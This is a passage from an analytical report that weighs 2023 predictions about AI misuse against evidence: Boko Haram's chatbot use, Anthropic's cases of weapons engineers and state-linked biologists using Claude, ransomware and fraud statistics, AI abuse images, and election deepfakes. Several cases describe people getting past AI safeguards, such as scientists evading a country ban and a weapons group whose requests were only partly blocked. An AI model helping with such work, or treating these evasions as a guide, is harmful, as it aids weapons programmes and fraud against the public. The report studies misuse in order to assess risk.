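Most of the weaknesses in this evidence concern AI's effects. The former members could say that their bombs got bigger after they began to consult AI, but the foreign networks that taught them to use chatbots have also long taught weapons skills, and practice alone improves bomb-making. People who have left a violent group may prefer to credit AI for the group's successes. And because the factions restricted access to AI, many members would have known about it only from their commanders. Juelich was careful not to claim that AI had made any attack possible, and she did not measure how much it had improved the group's abilities.

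The sources give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. Only the dates of the group's AI use matter for the predictions, and Chow reports that it used AI throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025.

### Weapons engineers who used Claude

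Anthropic's September 2026 report has the same limits as other company case reports, but it complements Juelich's interviews because the company could read what people asked. The company found six operations over the previous year in which someone used Claude for work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. It used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Banning the group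 may not have set it back far, because it had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

In Russia, a small team, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick out targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. One Chinese user produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The other two users, one in Moscow and one in China, used Claude for buying equipment and gathering intelligence.

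The people building weapons already had the expertise and the hardware. They used Claude for labour, much as the more skilled hackers did. That helps a weapons programme that is short of programmers, and Anthropic's records are much better evidence of it than anyone's recollection would be. But officials in 2023 described a different danger, because they were worried about terrorists who lacked the knowledge.

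### Biologists whose purpose nobody could establish

Anthropic also described five biological cases, all involving working scientists who had got round its ban on users in certain countries.

- Researchers wanted help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but it was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, though Claude later helped to edit some of the project's research papers.
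- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mostly clerical.
- A third user had Claude draft an entire grant application, in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
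- The last two projects were on venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

All of this research is dual-use, meaning that vaccine developers and weapons programmes can use the same knowledge. Anthropic conceded that in such technical fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", and it did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Sometimes the scientists may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

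A vague progress report is suspicious, but researchers also write vaguely to protect unpublished results. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It described the five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want to use American models, and said they were not evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

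That restraint is appropriate, and it makes the cases more credible. They are still very weak evidence on the fear behind Amodei's prediction, that AI would supply expertise to people who lack it, because these five already had training and institutions, and some probably had the viruses too. Controlled trials with beginners, which a later section covers, are a much better test.

### Is the terrorist threat overstated?

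Sceptics think it is, mainly because of how terrorists have behaved in the past. Terrorists tend to choose technology that is cheap, reliable and already in the shops. Broekaert and Clarke, who have written about how Islamic State innovates, describe a similar pattern and cite the man who scouted part of New Orleans with smart glasses before attacking New Year crowds there in 2025. In the early 2000s, governments worried about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction, and then about devastating cyberattacks. In the years that followed, many terrorists killed with knives and vehicles, and nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Al-Qaeda put substantial resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use them.

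Sceptics argue that a chatbot makes research and planning faster, but that slow research rarely held terrorists back. They also point out that the money and attention security agencies spend on imagined catastrophes are not available for stopping ordinary plots.

European governments' own assessments are consistent with this. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". But most of those reports came out in 2025, too early to reflect many of the AI-assisted plots. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, argues that AI will not transform terrorism overnight but will lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning.

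The sceptics were wrong about how far jihadist groups had taken up AI. Interviews in Juelich's study describe Boko Haram's training sessions, paid subscriptions and dedicated units. Even if we discount the interviews heavily, they are hard to reconcile with the usual view before the study, that jihadist groups were slow to take up AI and used it largely for propaganda.

Otherwise the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are looking for different kinds of evidence. Juelich's evidence is that the group has adopted AI. If commanders set up a unit, pay for accounts and keep using them, they presumably find AI useful, and she wants governments to act on that now. Sceptics want evidence of more frequent, deadlier or new kinds of attacks that the group could not have managed with the internet and its own experience. Juelich doesn't claim to have found that. The national security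 expert Rebecca Hersman, whose own research reached similar conclusions, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists were using AI for "operational assistance", such as choosing targets and basic help with bombs, more than for futuristic weapons.

Better data could settle the dispute. Investigators could match chat records to particular attacks and see whether the attackers followed the advice. Because Boko Haram's leaders trained only some commanders, someone with good military records could also compare attacks by trained and untrained commanders before and after the training. AI companies hold the chats, and governments hold the attack records. Hersman has proposed a centre where security-cleared staff from both could combine them.

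Until somebody does that, the most the evidence supports for the period up to 2025 is that organised terrorists adopted AI faster than most experts expected, and that it probably made some of them somewhat better at what they were already doing.

### Why three years without a biological attack prove little

No attackers are publicly known to have used AI in a mass-casualty biological attack. This is only weak evidence against the warnings given in 2023, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI, and we would expect a short period without one even if the risk had risen a lot.

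Suppose, for illustration, that before AI, the expected rate of mass-casualty biological attacks by terrorists was one every 50 years worldwide. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−rt). The table applies this formula to the three years since late 2023.

| Risk compared with before AI | Attacks expected in three years | Chance of no attack |
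|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.06 | 94% |
| 5 times as high | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10 times as high | 0.6 | 55% |
| 50 times as high | 3 | 5% |

So even if AI had made such attacks ten times as likely, we would probably still have seen none in three years. Someone who in 2023 thought "no change" and "a tenfold rise" were equally likely should now think the chance of no change is only about 63%. If there had been a tenfold rise, it would take 15 years for the chance of seeing no attacks to fall to 5%.

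The result depends on the assumed rate. With one attack every 20 years instead of every 50, the chance of seeing no attack despite a tenfold rise in risk falls to 22%, and the absence of attacks becomes some evidence against such a rise. However, the table assumes that the risk jumped at the start of the period. If it rose tenfold only in the third year, as models improved, the chance of seeing no attack is 79% at the original rate of one every 50 years.

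Three years without an attack are compatible with a tenfold rise in risk, but they are slightly better evidence that the risk has not risen, so they do not support alarm. They are also not good evidence that safeguards are working.

Counting serious attempts would help, because they are more common than successful attacks. If there were 20 attempts for every successful attack, we would expect about one attempt in three years at the old rate and twelve after a tenfold rise. Anyone with access to the records would find that increase hard to miss. But intelligence agencies seldom publish such records, and Anthropic's five cases show that an attempt can be hard to recognise.

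### Verdicts on two predictions

| Prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Physical supply chains almost certainly remain an impediment to sophisticated attacks | still an impediment at the end of 2025: supported | still an impediment at the end of 2024: supported | borne out |
| 12. AI can help terrorists and other violent people gather knowledge for physical attacks | violent people used it this way by the end of 2024: supported | AI could demonstrably do this by the end of 2025: supported | borne out |

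The better evidence for prediction 11 is that people with access to AI still had trouble obtaining goods. The lack of a mass-casualty attack doesn't support it, since attackers might have lacked skill or motivation rather than materials. Boko Haram had trained AI units and used them partly to identify captured equipment, which suggests it couldn't simply order what it wanted. The Moscow buyer in Anthropic's report, who was probably working for government and defence customers, went to great lengths to get European goods past export controls. His case dates from after the deadline, but the obstacle is unlikely to have disappeared by 2025 and come back in 2026.

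The officials deserve only modest credit, because few people would have disputed the prediction in 2023. They also treated supply chains as a physical problem that AI would not solve, and overlooked how much of buying restricted goods is paperwork. The Moscow buyer had Claude find suppliers and write the letters.

The strict reading of prediction 12 rests on two cases. Former Boko Haram members described using AI for attack planning and explosives throughout 2024. The Las Vegas explosion took place on 1 January 2025, so the man must have used AI to plan it by the end of 2024. Neither case involved chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which officials also mentioned in the prediction. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* and other accounts of Juelich's study describe bombs, weapons maintenance and tactics. Some former members were open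 to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. The verdict therefore covers only conventional attacks. If officials were mainly warning about unconventional weapons, the prediction was only partly borne out.

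## Crime statistics on cyberattacks, fraud and abuse images

Case reports can show that criminals use AI, but not that AI has made crime grow. Two of the predictions were about such growth. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks in the two years to January 2026 (prediction 4), and the UK Government thought criminals' use of AI was highly likely to accelerate eight kinds of crime (prediction 6).

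### More ransomware attacks, less ransom

Ransomware is among the best-documented kinds of hacking, partly because the gangs publicize their victims. When a victim refuses to pay, the gang usually names it on a "leak site" and threatens to publish its files. *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), by the US government's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), counts these claims. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, uses banks' reports of suspicious payments in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). The company Chainalysis traces ransoms through public records of cryptocurrency transactions. Its latest totals are in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) totals the complaints that victims file with the bureau.

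| Series | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks claimed or reported worldwide (CTIIC) | 2,593 | 4,591 | 5,289 | – |
| Incidents in US bank reports (FinCEN) | 1,206 | 1,512 | 1,476 | – |
| Complaints to the FBI | – | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 |
| Ransoms traced worldwide (Chainalysis) | – | $1.25bn | $892m | $820m |
| Ransoms in US bank reports (FinCEN) | – | $1.1bn | $734m | – |

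The 2023 figure for traced ransoms comes from Halcyon's *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024*. For 2025, Chainalysis used a different leak-site count, which showed that claimed victims rose 50% to a record.

Claimed attacks rose by 77% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and about 50% in 2025. The biggest jump came before the NCSC's forecast, at a time when Microsoft was finding hackers using LLMs for little more than research and simple scripts. CTIIC's *Ransomware Attacks Surge in 2023; Attacks on Healthcare Sector Nearly Double* (2024) gives four reasons for that jump, none of which is AI: more frequent attacks, better tracking by security firms, more leaks after victims refused to pay, and campaigns that exploited previously unknown software flaws. The NCSC wrote that rising volume would indicate effective use of AI, but volume had just risen by 77% with hardly any use of AI.

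The number of victims named on leak sites also depends on how many refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 100 companies each year and name only those that don't pay. If 60 pay one year and 30 the next, the number of names rises from 40 to 70, a 75% increase, even though the number of attacks stayed the same. This effect probably inflated the 2025 figure, because Chainalysis estimated that the share of victims who paid fell that year to 28%, possibly the lowest ever. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had also reposted old victims or copied names from rivals' sites. Complaints to the FBI, which don't depend on what gangs choose to publish, rose by 14% in 2025. Attacks very likely increased, but by less than the leak sites suggest.

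Traced ransom payments, by contrast, fell by more than a quarter in 2024 and roughly levelled off in 2025. The 8% fall in 2025 may well disappear, since Chainalysis finds more payments as time passes. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. FinCEN linked the 2024 fall to police operations against two of the largest gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. Chainalysis also credited better incident response and closer attention from regulators. If AI was making the gangs more effective in these years, other factors outweighed its effect on ransom payments.

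Ransoms are a poor measure of harm, though. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Of these, 18 had the potential to seriously disrupt essential services, a rise of nearly 50%. But the agency helped with 429 incidents in total, against 430 the year before. Attacks on Britain therefore seem to have become more serious rather than more numerous, unless the agency became more willing to call an incident significant.

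There is no public evidence that the Jaguar Land Rover attack depended on AI. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* attributes many of the British incidents to hostile states or capable criminal groups. Both could do a lot of damage before they had LLMs.

A few clues do point to AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access to ransomware gangs. The average price of that access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to the firm Darkweb IQ, which attributed the fall to automation, "AI-assisted tooling" and a glut of stolen passwords. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, malicious email and phishing accounted for half of break-ins, and for the first time in four years software flaws were not the leading cause. We would expect this if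 AI had improved phishing more than other techniques, but also if companies had got better at patching their software. Arete (2026) observed that gangs appeared to be using AI more to find valuable material in stolen files, as the NCSC had predicted.

Ransomware attacks kept increasing after the NCSC's deadline. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier.

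### What Americans reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has collected reports from the public since 2000, and its figures cover most of the crimes in prediction 6. Reported losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2023. The 2025 figures are also the first to include the number of "AI related" complaints.

| Type of crime | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Change | AI-related losses, 2025 |
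|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4,570m | $8,649m | +89% | $632m (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | $2,947m | $3,047m | +3% | $30m (1.0%) |
| Fake technical support | $925m | $2,135m | +131% | $19m (0.9%) |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $653m | $929m | +42% | $19m (2.0%) |
| Impersonation of officials | $394m | $798m | +102% | $7m (0.9%) |
| All reported crime | $12.5bn | $20.9bn | +67% | $893m (4.3%) |

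Losses were growing even faster before criminals had chatbots, by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, compared with 29% a year from 2023 to 2025. The annual increases did get larger in dollars, at more than $4 billion in both 2024 and 2025, which could be read as an acceleration. But the yearly totals alone don't suggest that a major new tool for fraud arrived at the end of 2022.

The breakdown by crime also fits poorly with the AI explanation. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee to send money. This was the standard example of LLM misuse in the 2023 warnings, because the crime can depend on one convincing email. Losses from it barely changed, while losses from fake technical support, which often involves a person on the telephone, more than doubled.

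The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. The label would therefore cover a victim who put money into a fictitious AI trading program, even if the fraudster never used AI, but not a victim who exchanged messages with an LLM for months and believed it was a person. Nobody knows whether the crimes wrongly included outnumber the AI crimes missed.

AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The FBI took this gap to demonstrate that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That doesn't follow, because the gap could be just as large if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

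Losses labelled as AI-related came to $893 million in 2025. If none of them would have happened without AI, they would account for about 11% of the $8.4 billion rise in losses since 2023. For AI to explain the whole rise, victims would have to have overlooked its role in roughly nine-tenths of the losses it caused, measured in dollars. This is possible, but the statistics are not evidence for it.

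### Other reasons for a rise

Changes in reporting affect almost every category in the FBI's data. Complaints about threats of violence nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, and complaints of harassment more than doubled. AI is probably not the main reason for either increase, and more people may have been turning to the FBI's website. Total phishing complaints fell by 36% over the same two years, while those from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in who files complaints, or in how the FBI classifies them, is a likelier explanation for a rise that large than a change in whom criminals target. This makes the phishing figures nearly useless as a test of prediction 6.

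Cryptocurrency was involved in more than half of the losses reported in 2025. Bitcoin's average price that year was roughly three times its 2023 average, which makes a theft of the same number of coins roughly three times as large in dollars and a fake investment scheme more tempting. But the higher price can't explain the whole increase either, because losses involving cryptocurrency rose by 22% in 2025, while all other losses rose by about 30%.

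A single theft can also dominate a year's total, so annual figures for cryptocurrency theft mostly reflect how much one group of North Korean hackers stole. Hackers took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, about 40% of all the cryptocurrency stolen in heists that year, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). Three thefts made up more than two-thirds of the total.

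### The British figures

In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, the share of businesses reporting a breach or attack in the previous 12 months was 39% in 2022, 32% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The 2024 increase followed a fall, and the survey's questions about breaches changed that year, so the increase may not mean that attacks became more common. The survey counts only the attacks that businesses notice, so the count could go down if AI made phishing emails harder to recognise.

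The Crime Survey for England and Wales is based on interviews with a large sample of people, so it includes fraud that was never reported to the police. It estimated 3.5 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2023, 3.2 million the following year and 4.2 million in the year to March 2025. The amount stolen through payment fraud stayed at about £1.2 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Neither series separates out fraud that used AI.

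The closest available comparison is between Britain and the United States. Fraudsters could use the same chatbots against victims in both countries, but in 2024 losses reported to the FBI rose by a third while losses recorded by British banks stayed flat. The two series cover different things, and the British one, from UK Finance, omits many losses that its members don't handle as fraud. Even so, the contrast suggests that national conditions, such as how hard banks try to stop suspicious payments, affected losses that year more than AI's capabilities did. AI may still have increased the number of attempts.

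### A fake meeting in Hong Kong

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

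This case is an example of clear attribution. We know what the fraudsters faked and how much they took. We also have some idea of what would have happened without AI, because the employee doubted the written message until the call removed the doubt. A skilled fraudster might have found another way, but AI probably caused this loss.

Few cases are as well documented as the Arup fraud. Arup's loss equals more than four-fifths of the losses Americans reported from AI-related business email compromise in 2025. Either such frauds are rare, or most victims never find out how they were deceived.

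Reports from AI companies suggest that victims can't see much of the help criminals get from AI. In August 2025 Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that used Claude and other models to write emotionally intelligent messages for romance scammers. The September 2026 cases from Anthropic include a network of fake dating apps and an online shop for stolen payment cards, whose owner worked on it using access to Claude stolen from another company. Someone whose card details were sold there would have no reason to mention AI to the police. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to carry them out, so AI may also have prevented losses that no statistics record.

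### Abuse images, where AI is what gets counted

With child sexual abuse images, we don't have to ask whether an image made by AI would have existed without it. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, examine each image and judge whether AI made it.

The IWF confirmed AI-made abuse material in 51 reports in 2023 and 245 in 2024. One report can cover many images, and the 2024 reports contained more than 7,600. Analysts found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, after video generators had improved greatly. In the FBI's figures for 2025, only 214 of 7,239 complaints about crimes against children mentioned AI, presumably because a family reporting abuse rarely knows how an image was made.

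The IWF's counts also have weaknesses. Its staff search for this material, so they find more when they search more, and they may mistake some AI images for photographs as the images become more realistic. But no plausible increase in searching could account for the rise from 13 videos to 3,440. The counts also don't show whether AI images add to the total amount of abuse material or partly replace other images, though offenders often use AI to make new images of real children, who are harmed either way. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* (2026), gives a similar explanation, that accessible tools had "substantially lowered the barrier" to making harmful content at scale.

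### Verdicts on predictions 4 and 6

Both predictions are causal, so the strict reading requires evidence that AI caused the increase. The deadline for prediction 6 is the end of 2024 on the strict reading and the end of 2025 on the lenient one.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Volume of cyberattacks | claimed ransomware attacks rose in 2024 and 2025, and some attackers used AI; cause not shown | partly borne out |
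| 4. Impact of cyberattacks | ransoms fell, but serious incidents in Britain more than doubled; cause not shown | partly borne out |
| 6. Scams and fraud | US losses up 67% from 2023 to 2025, British bank losses flat to 2024; AI use well documented | partly borne out |
| 6. Impersonation | complaints about fake officials more than doubled; few mention AI | partly borne out |
| 6. Ransomware | growth slowed in 2024 and picked up in 2025; criminals used AI to write it | partly borne out |
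| 6. Currency theft | a few huge thefts dominate, and AI's part in them is unknown | cannot be settled |
| 6. Data harvesting | complaints about stolen personal data up 21% from 2023 to 2025; AI agents stole data from at least one criminal's victims | partly borne out |
| 6. Child sexual abuse images | confirmed AI reports nearly quintupled in 2024 | borne out |
| 6. Voice cloning | well-documented cases such as Arup, but no count from before 2023 | partly borne out |

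Both predictions are therefore partly borne out. The impact half of prediction 4 is the closest call. The NCSC wrote about the impact of attacks, which includes harm to victims who don't pay, such as a factory that stands idle because its owner refuses. If impact meant only what gangs earned, the prediction would be wrong, since traced ransoms per claimed victim fell by at least 30% in 2025, even using the higher total Chainalysis expects.

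The verdict on voice cloning is generous because it rests on individual cases and common sense rather than a measured trend. Convincing cloning tools were new and cheap, so fraudsters almost certainly used them more in 2025 than in 2023.

The British officials used "almost certainly" and "highly likely" to predict that AI would increase the totals for these crimes. Except for abuse images, no statistics available then or since could have justified that much confidence. The wording would have suited a prediction that criminals would use AI in these crimes, which they plainly did. For abuse images, the officials did not indicate how fast the numbers would grow.

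## Counts of AI fakes and influence operations in elections

Election fakes are easier to count than most misuse of AI because they only work if people see them. Several groups kept lists of these fakes in 2024, when almost two billion people were due to vote in national elections.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used published reports of AI use and counted only the cases it could confirm. Before the British election, its researchers looked at 112 national elections and found signs of AI interference in 19, as Horton (2024) reported in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*. For that summer's votes they counted only fakes that had gone viral, and IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) gives the totals. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists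 at Princeton University, took the 78 cases collected by WIRED magazine and sorted them by purpose in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In December 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported how much of the misinformation rated by its fact-checking partners around major elections was AI content about politics or social issues.

| Who counted | Elections | Result |
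|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute | 112 national elections since January 2023 | AI interference in 19 |
| Turing Institute | UK, July 2024 | 16 viral cases |
| Turing Institute | European Parliament and France, summer 2024 | 11 viral cases |
| WIRED | worldwide, 2024 | 78 uses of AI, 39 of them deceptive |
| German Marshall Fund | worldwide, from September 2023 | 133 deepfakes |
| Meta | major elections, 2024 | under 1% of fact-checked misinformation |

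These numbers are low. Canada's Communications Security Establishment had found online disinformation in every national election it checked, while the Turing Institute found AI in about one in six of the elections on its own list.

Half of WIRED's cases were not attempts to deceive. One candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his messages and openly used a clone of his voice to read them out. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost to make without AI, using a video editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Fakes made without AI, such as a slowed-down speech or a clip with the word "not" cut out, were also far more common. A count of misinformation about the 2024 US election found seven of these "cheap fakes" for every AI fake, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

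The cost argument works well for a single fake but less well for a thousand. At $300 each, a thousand would cost $300,000, and AI could cut that to almost nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part has always been getting people to look at a fake, and that the people most willing to look already agree with its message.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study based on interviews in Taiwan and India, offers a different explanation for the low numbers. Influencers and political consultants told the researchers that they made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because a hidden smear could land them in court or ruin their reputation. If fear of these consequences is keeping the numbers low, they could rise quickly wherever the consequences stop, whereas cheaper and better AI would change little if the limit is voters' attention.

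The US campaign produced more AI fakes than the European ones, though the Turing Institute still called the volume moderate. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) summarises the institute's analysis of how three of the best-known fakes spread. One was a parody video in which Kamala Harris appeared to insult herself. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, with no sign of bots, and its spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another was a doctored picture of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Three of the ten most influential accounts that spread it belonged to news organisations and one to a fact-checker, so a fake's measured reach can include posts saying it is fake.

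Meta's figure is the lowest partly because it has the broadest denominator, which includes every false written claim and old photograph its partners rated. Meta also sells AI tools. Nobody can repeat the measurement for later American elections, because Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its US fact-checking programme.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

People who think AI has already damaged elections usually cite one of three cases.

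Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. The clip came out during the legal pre-election silence, when the media could not easily respond. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) warned in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* that an AI-enabled operation would be hard to identify and discredit in the last hours or days of a campaign.

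Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, lost, and many commentators linked the loss to the clip. The winning party, Smer, finished about five percentage points ahead, or roughly 148,000 votes. To decide the result, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer in two days, or keep twice that number at home. Exit polls had wrongly shown Progressive Slovakia in front, which made the result look like a sudden reversal. The clip can't explain that error, because the people polled had already voted and had had two days to hear it. The clip may have lost the party some votes, but there is no good evidence that it changed who won.

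The American case is better documented. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician, who made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a human impersonator could have made the same recording. PolitiFact thought the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it, and the size of the fine may be one reason nobody did.

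Romania's case is the most serious, and AI's role in it is the least clear. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single digits for most of the campaign, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Romanian intelligence documents described paid influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before polling day. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

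The court objected to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, and to undeclared funding, but it did not identify a particular AI-made fake. The documents mostly describe coordinated accounts and hidden money, which campaigns used long before LLMs. TikTok's recommendation system is also AI, in that it learns what to show people, but the predictions of 2023 were about AI that creates content. Someone may well have used an LLM to write comments for the accounts. On the public evidence, though, covert promotion spoiled this election, and it would be a mistake to count it as a deepfake case.

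Taiwan's January 2024 election offers a clearer example of a state using AI. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) describes deepfake videos that promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft traced the operation to China and called it the first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. The videos were quickly exposed, and the candidate Beijing liked least won the election.

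### Operations that AI companies removed

Lists of fakes leave out much of what an influence operation does, such as posting ordinary comments under the names of hundreds of invented people. AI companies and social networks can see more of this activity.

OpenAI grades the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale measures how far an operation's material travels:

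- Category 1 stays in one community on one platform.
- Category 2 spreads either to several communities or to several platforms.
- Category 3 does both.
- Category 4 gets into the mainstream media.
- Category 5 wins the support of celebrities or politicians.
- Category 6 leads to a change of policy or a risk of violence.

In May 2024 OpenAI described the first five influence operations it had identified, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and rated none above category 2. That October it reported that the election-related deception with the widest reach had been a hoax *about* AI. A social media account's posts seemed to reveal that it was a Russian bot running on OpenAI's model, but the company found that its model had not written them.

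Meta removed about 20 new covert influence operations in 2024 and said that AI had given their operators only incremental gains. Its investigators look for coordinated behavior among fake accounts, which they can spot whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported on a commercial service that ran more than 100 invented personas for paying clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' posts and decided when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers influence operations, and lists state propaganda institutions among the users Anthropic caught.

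The companies' results agree with those of outside investigators. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had mainly made influence operations faster and larger, rather than more sophisticated and deceptive as researchers had expected. Much of the output was what the report's subtitle calls "AI slop". The British officials had predicted an increase in "scale, persuasiveness and frequency", and this evidence supports their predictions about scale and frequency.

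Low grades on the Breakout Scale are only somewhat reassuring. A company that closes an operation's accounts early limits its reach, so the grade partly reflects how quickly the company acted. The scale also measures how far a message spread, not whether anyone believed it. The service that Anthropic caught seems to have wanted long, quiet relationships with real users more than a single viral success, and such an operation could get a low grade while doing what its clients paid for.

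### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Fakes got better after 2024, and people found new uses for them. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, reviewed the 2025 elections for the Turing Institute. He found financial scams that used candidates' faces, attempts to keep voters at home, and fakes that were harder to debunk. He also described people planting false text online so that chatbots would repeat it.

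Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 had the kind of fake officials had feared. Days before the vote, a video imitating the national broadcaster's news showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She complained, platforms took it down, and she won with about 63% of the vote. Her margin was so large that the result is weak evidence of what the same video could do in a close race.

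In the United States, some of the most visible AI fakes now come from the government. In early 2026, critics accused the White House of altering a photograph of a protester arrested in Minnesota so that she appeared to be crying. An official replied that "the memes will continue", according to Global News' *As AI 'very quickly' blurs truth and fiction* (2026). The 2023 warnings were about foreign states, activists and criminals. Hardly any mentioned that elected leaders might post AI fakes under their own names, and counts of covert operations exclude those posts.

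No count comparable to those of 2024 seems to have appeared in the month since the US midterms of November 2026, so it is not yet possible to say whether deliberate fakes were more common in the midterms than in 2024. Millions of Americans now ask chatbots about elections, as Hendrix (2026) noted that August in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Some of the answers are wrong, but unintended chatbot errors are not misuse.

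### What a count leaves out

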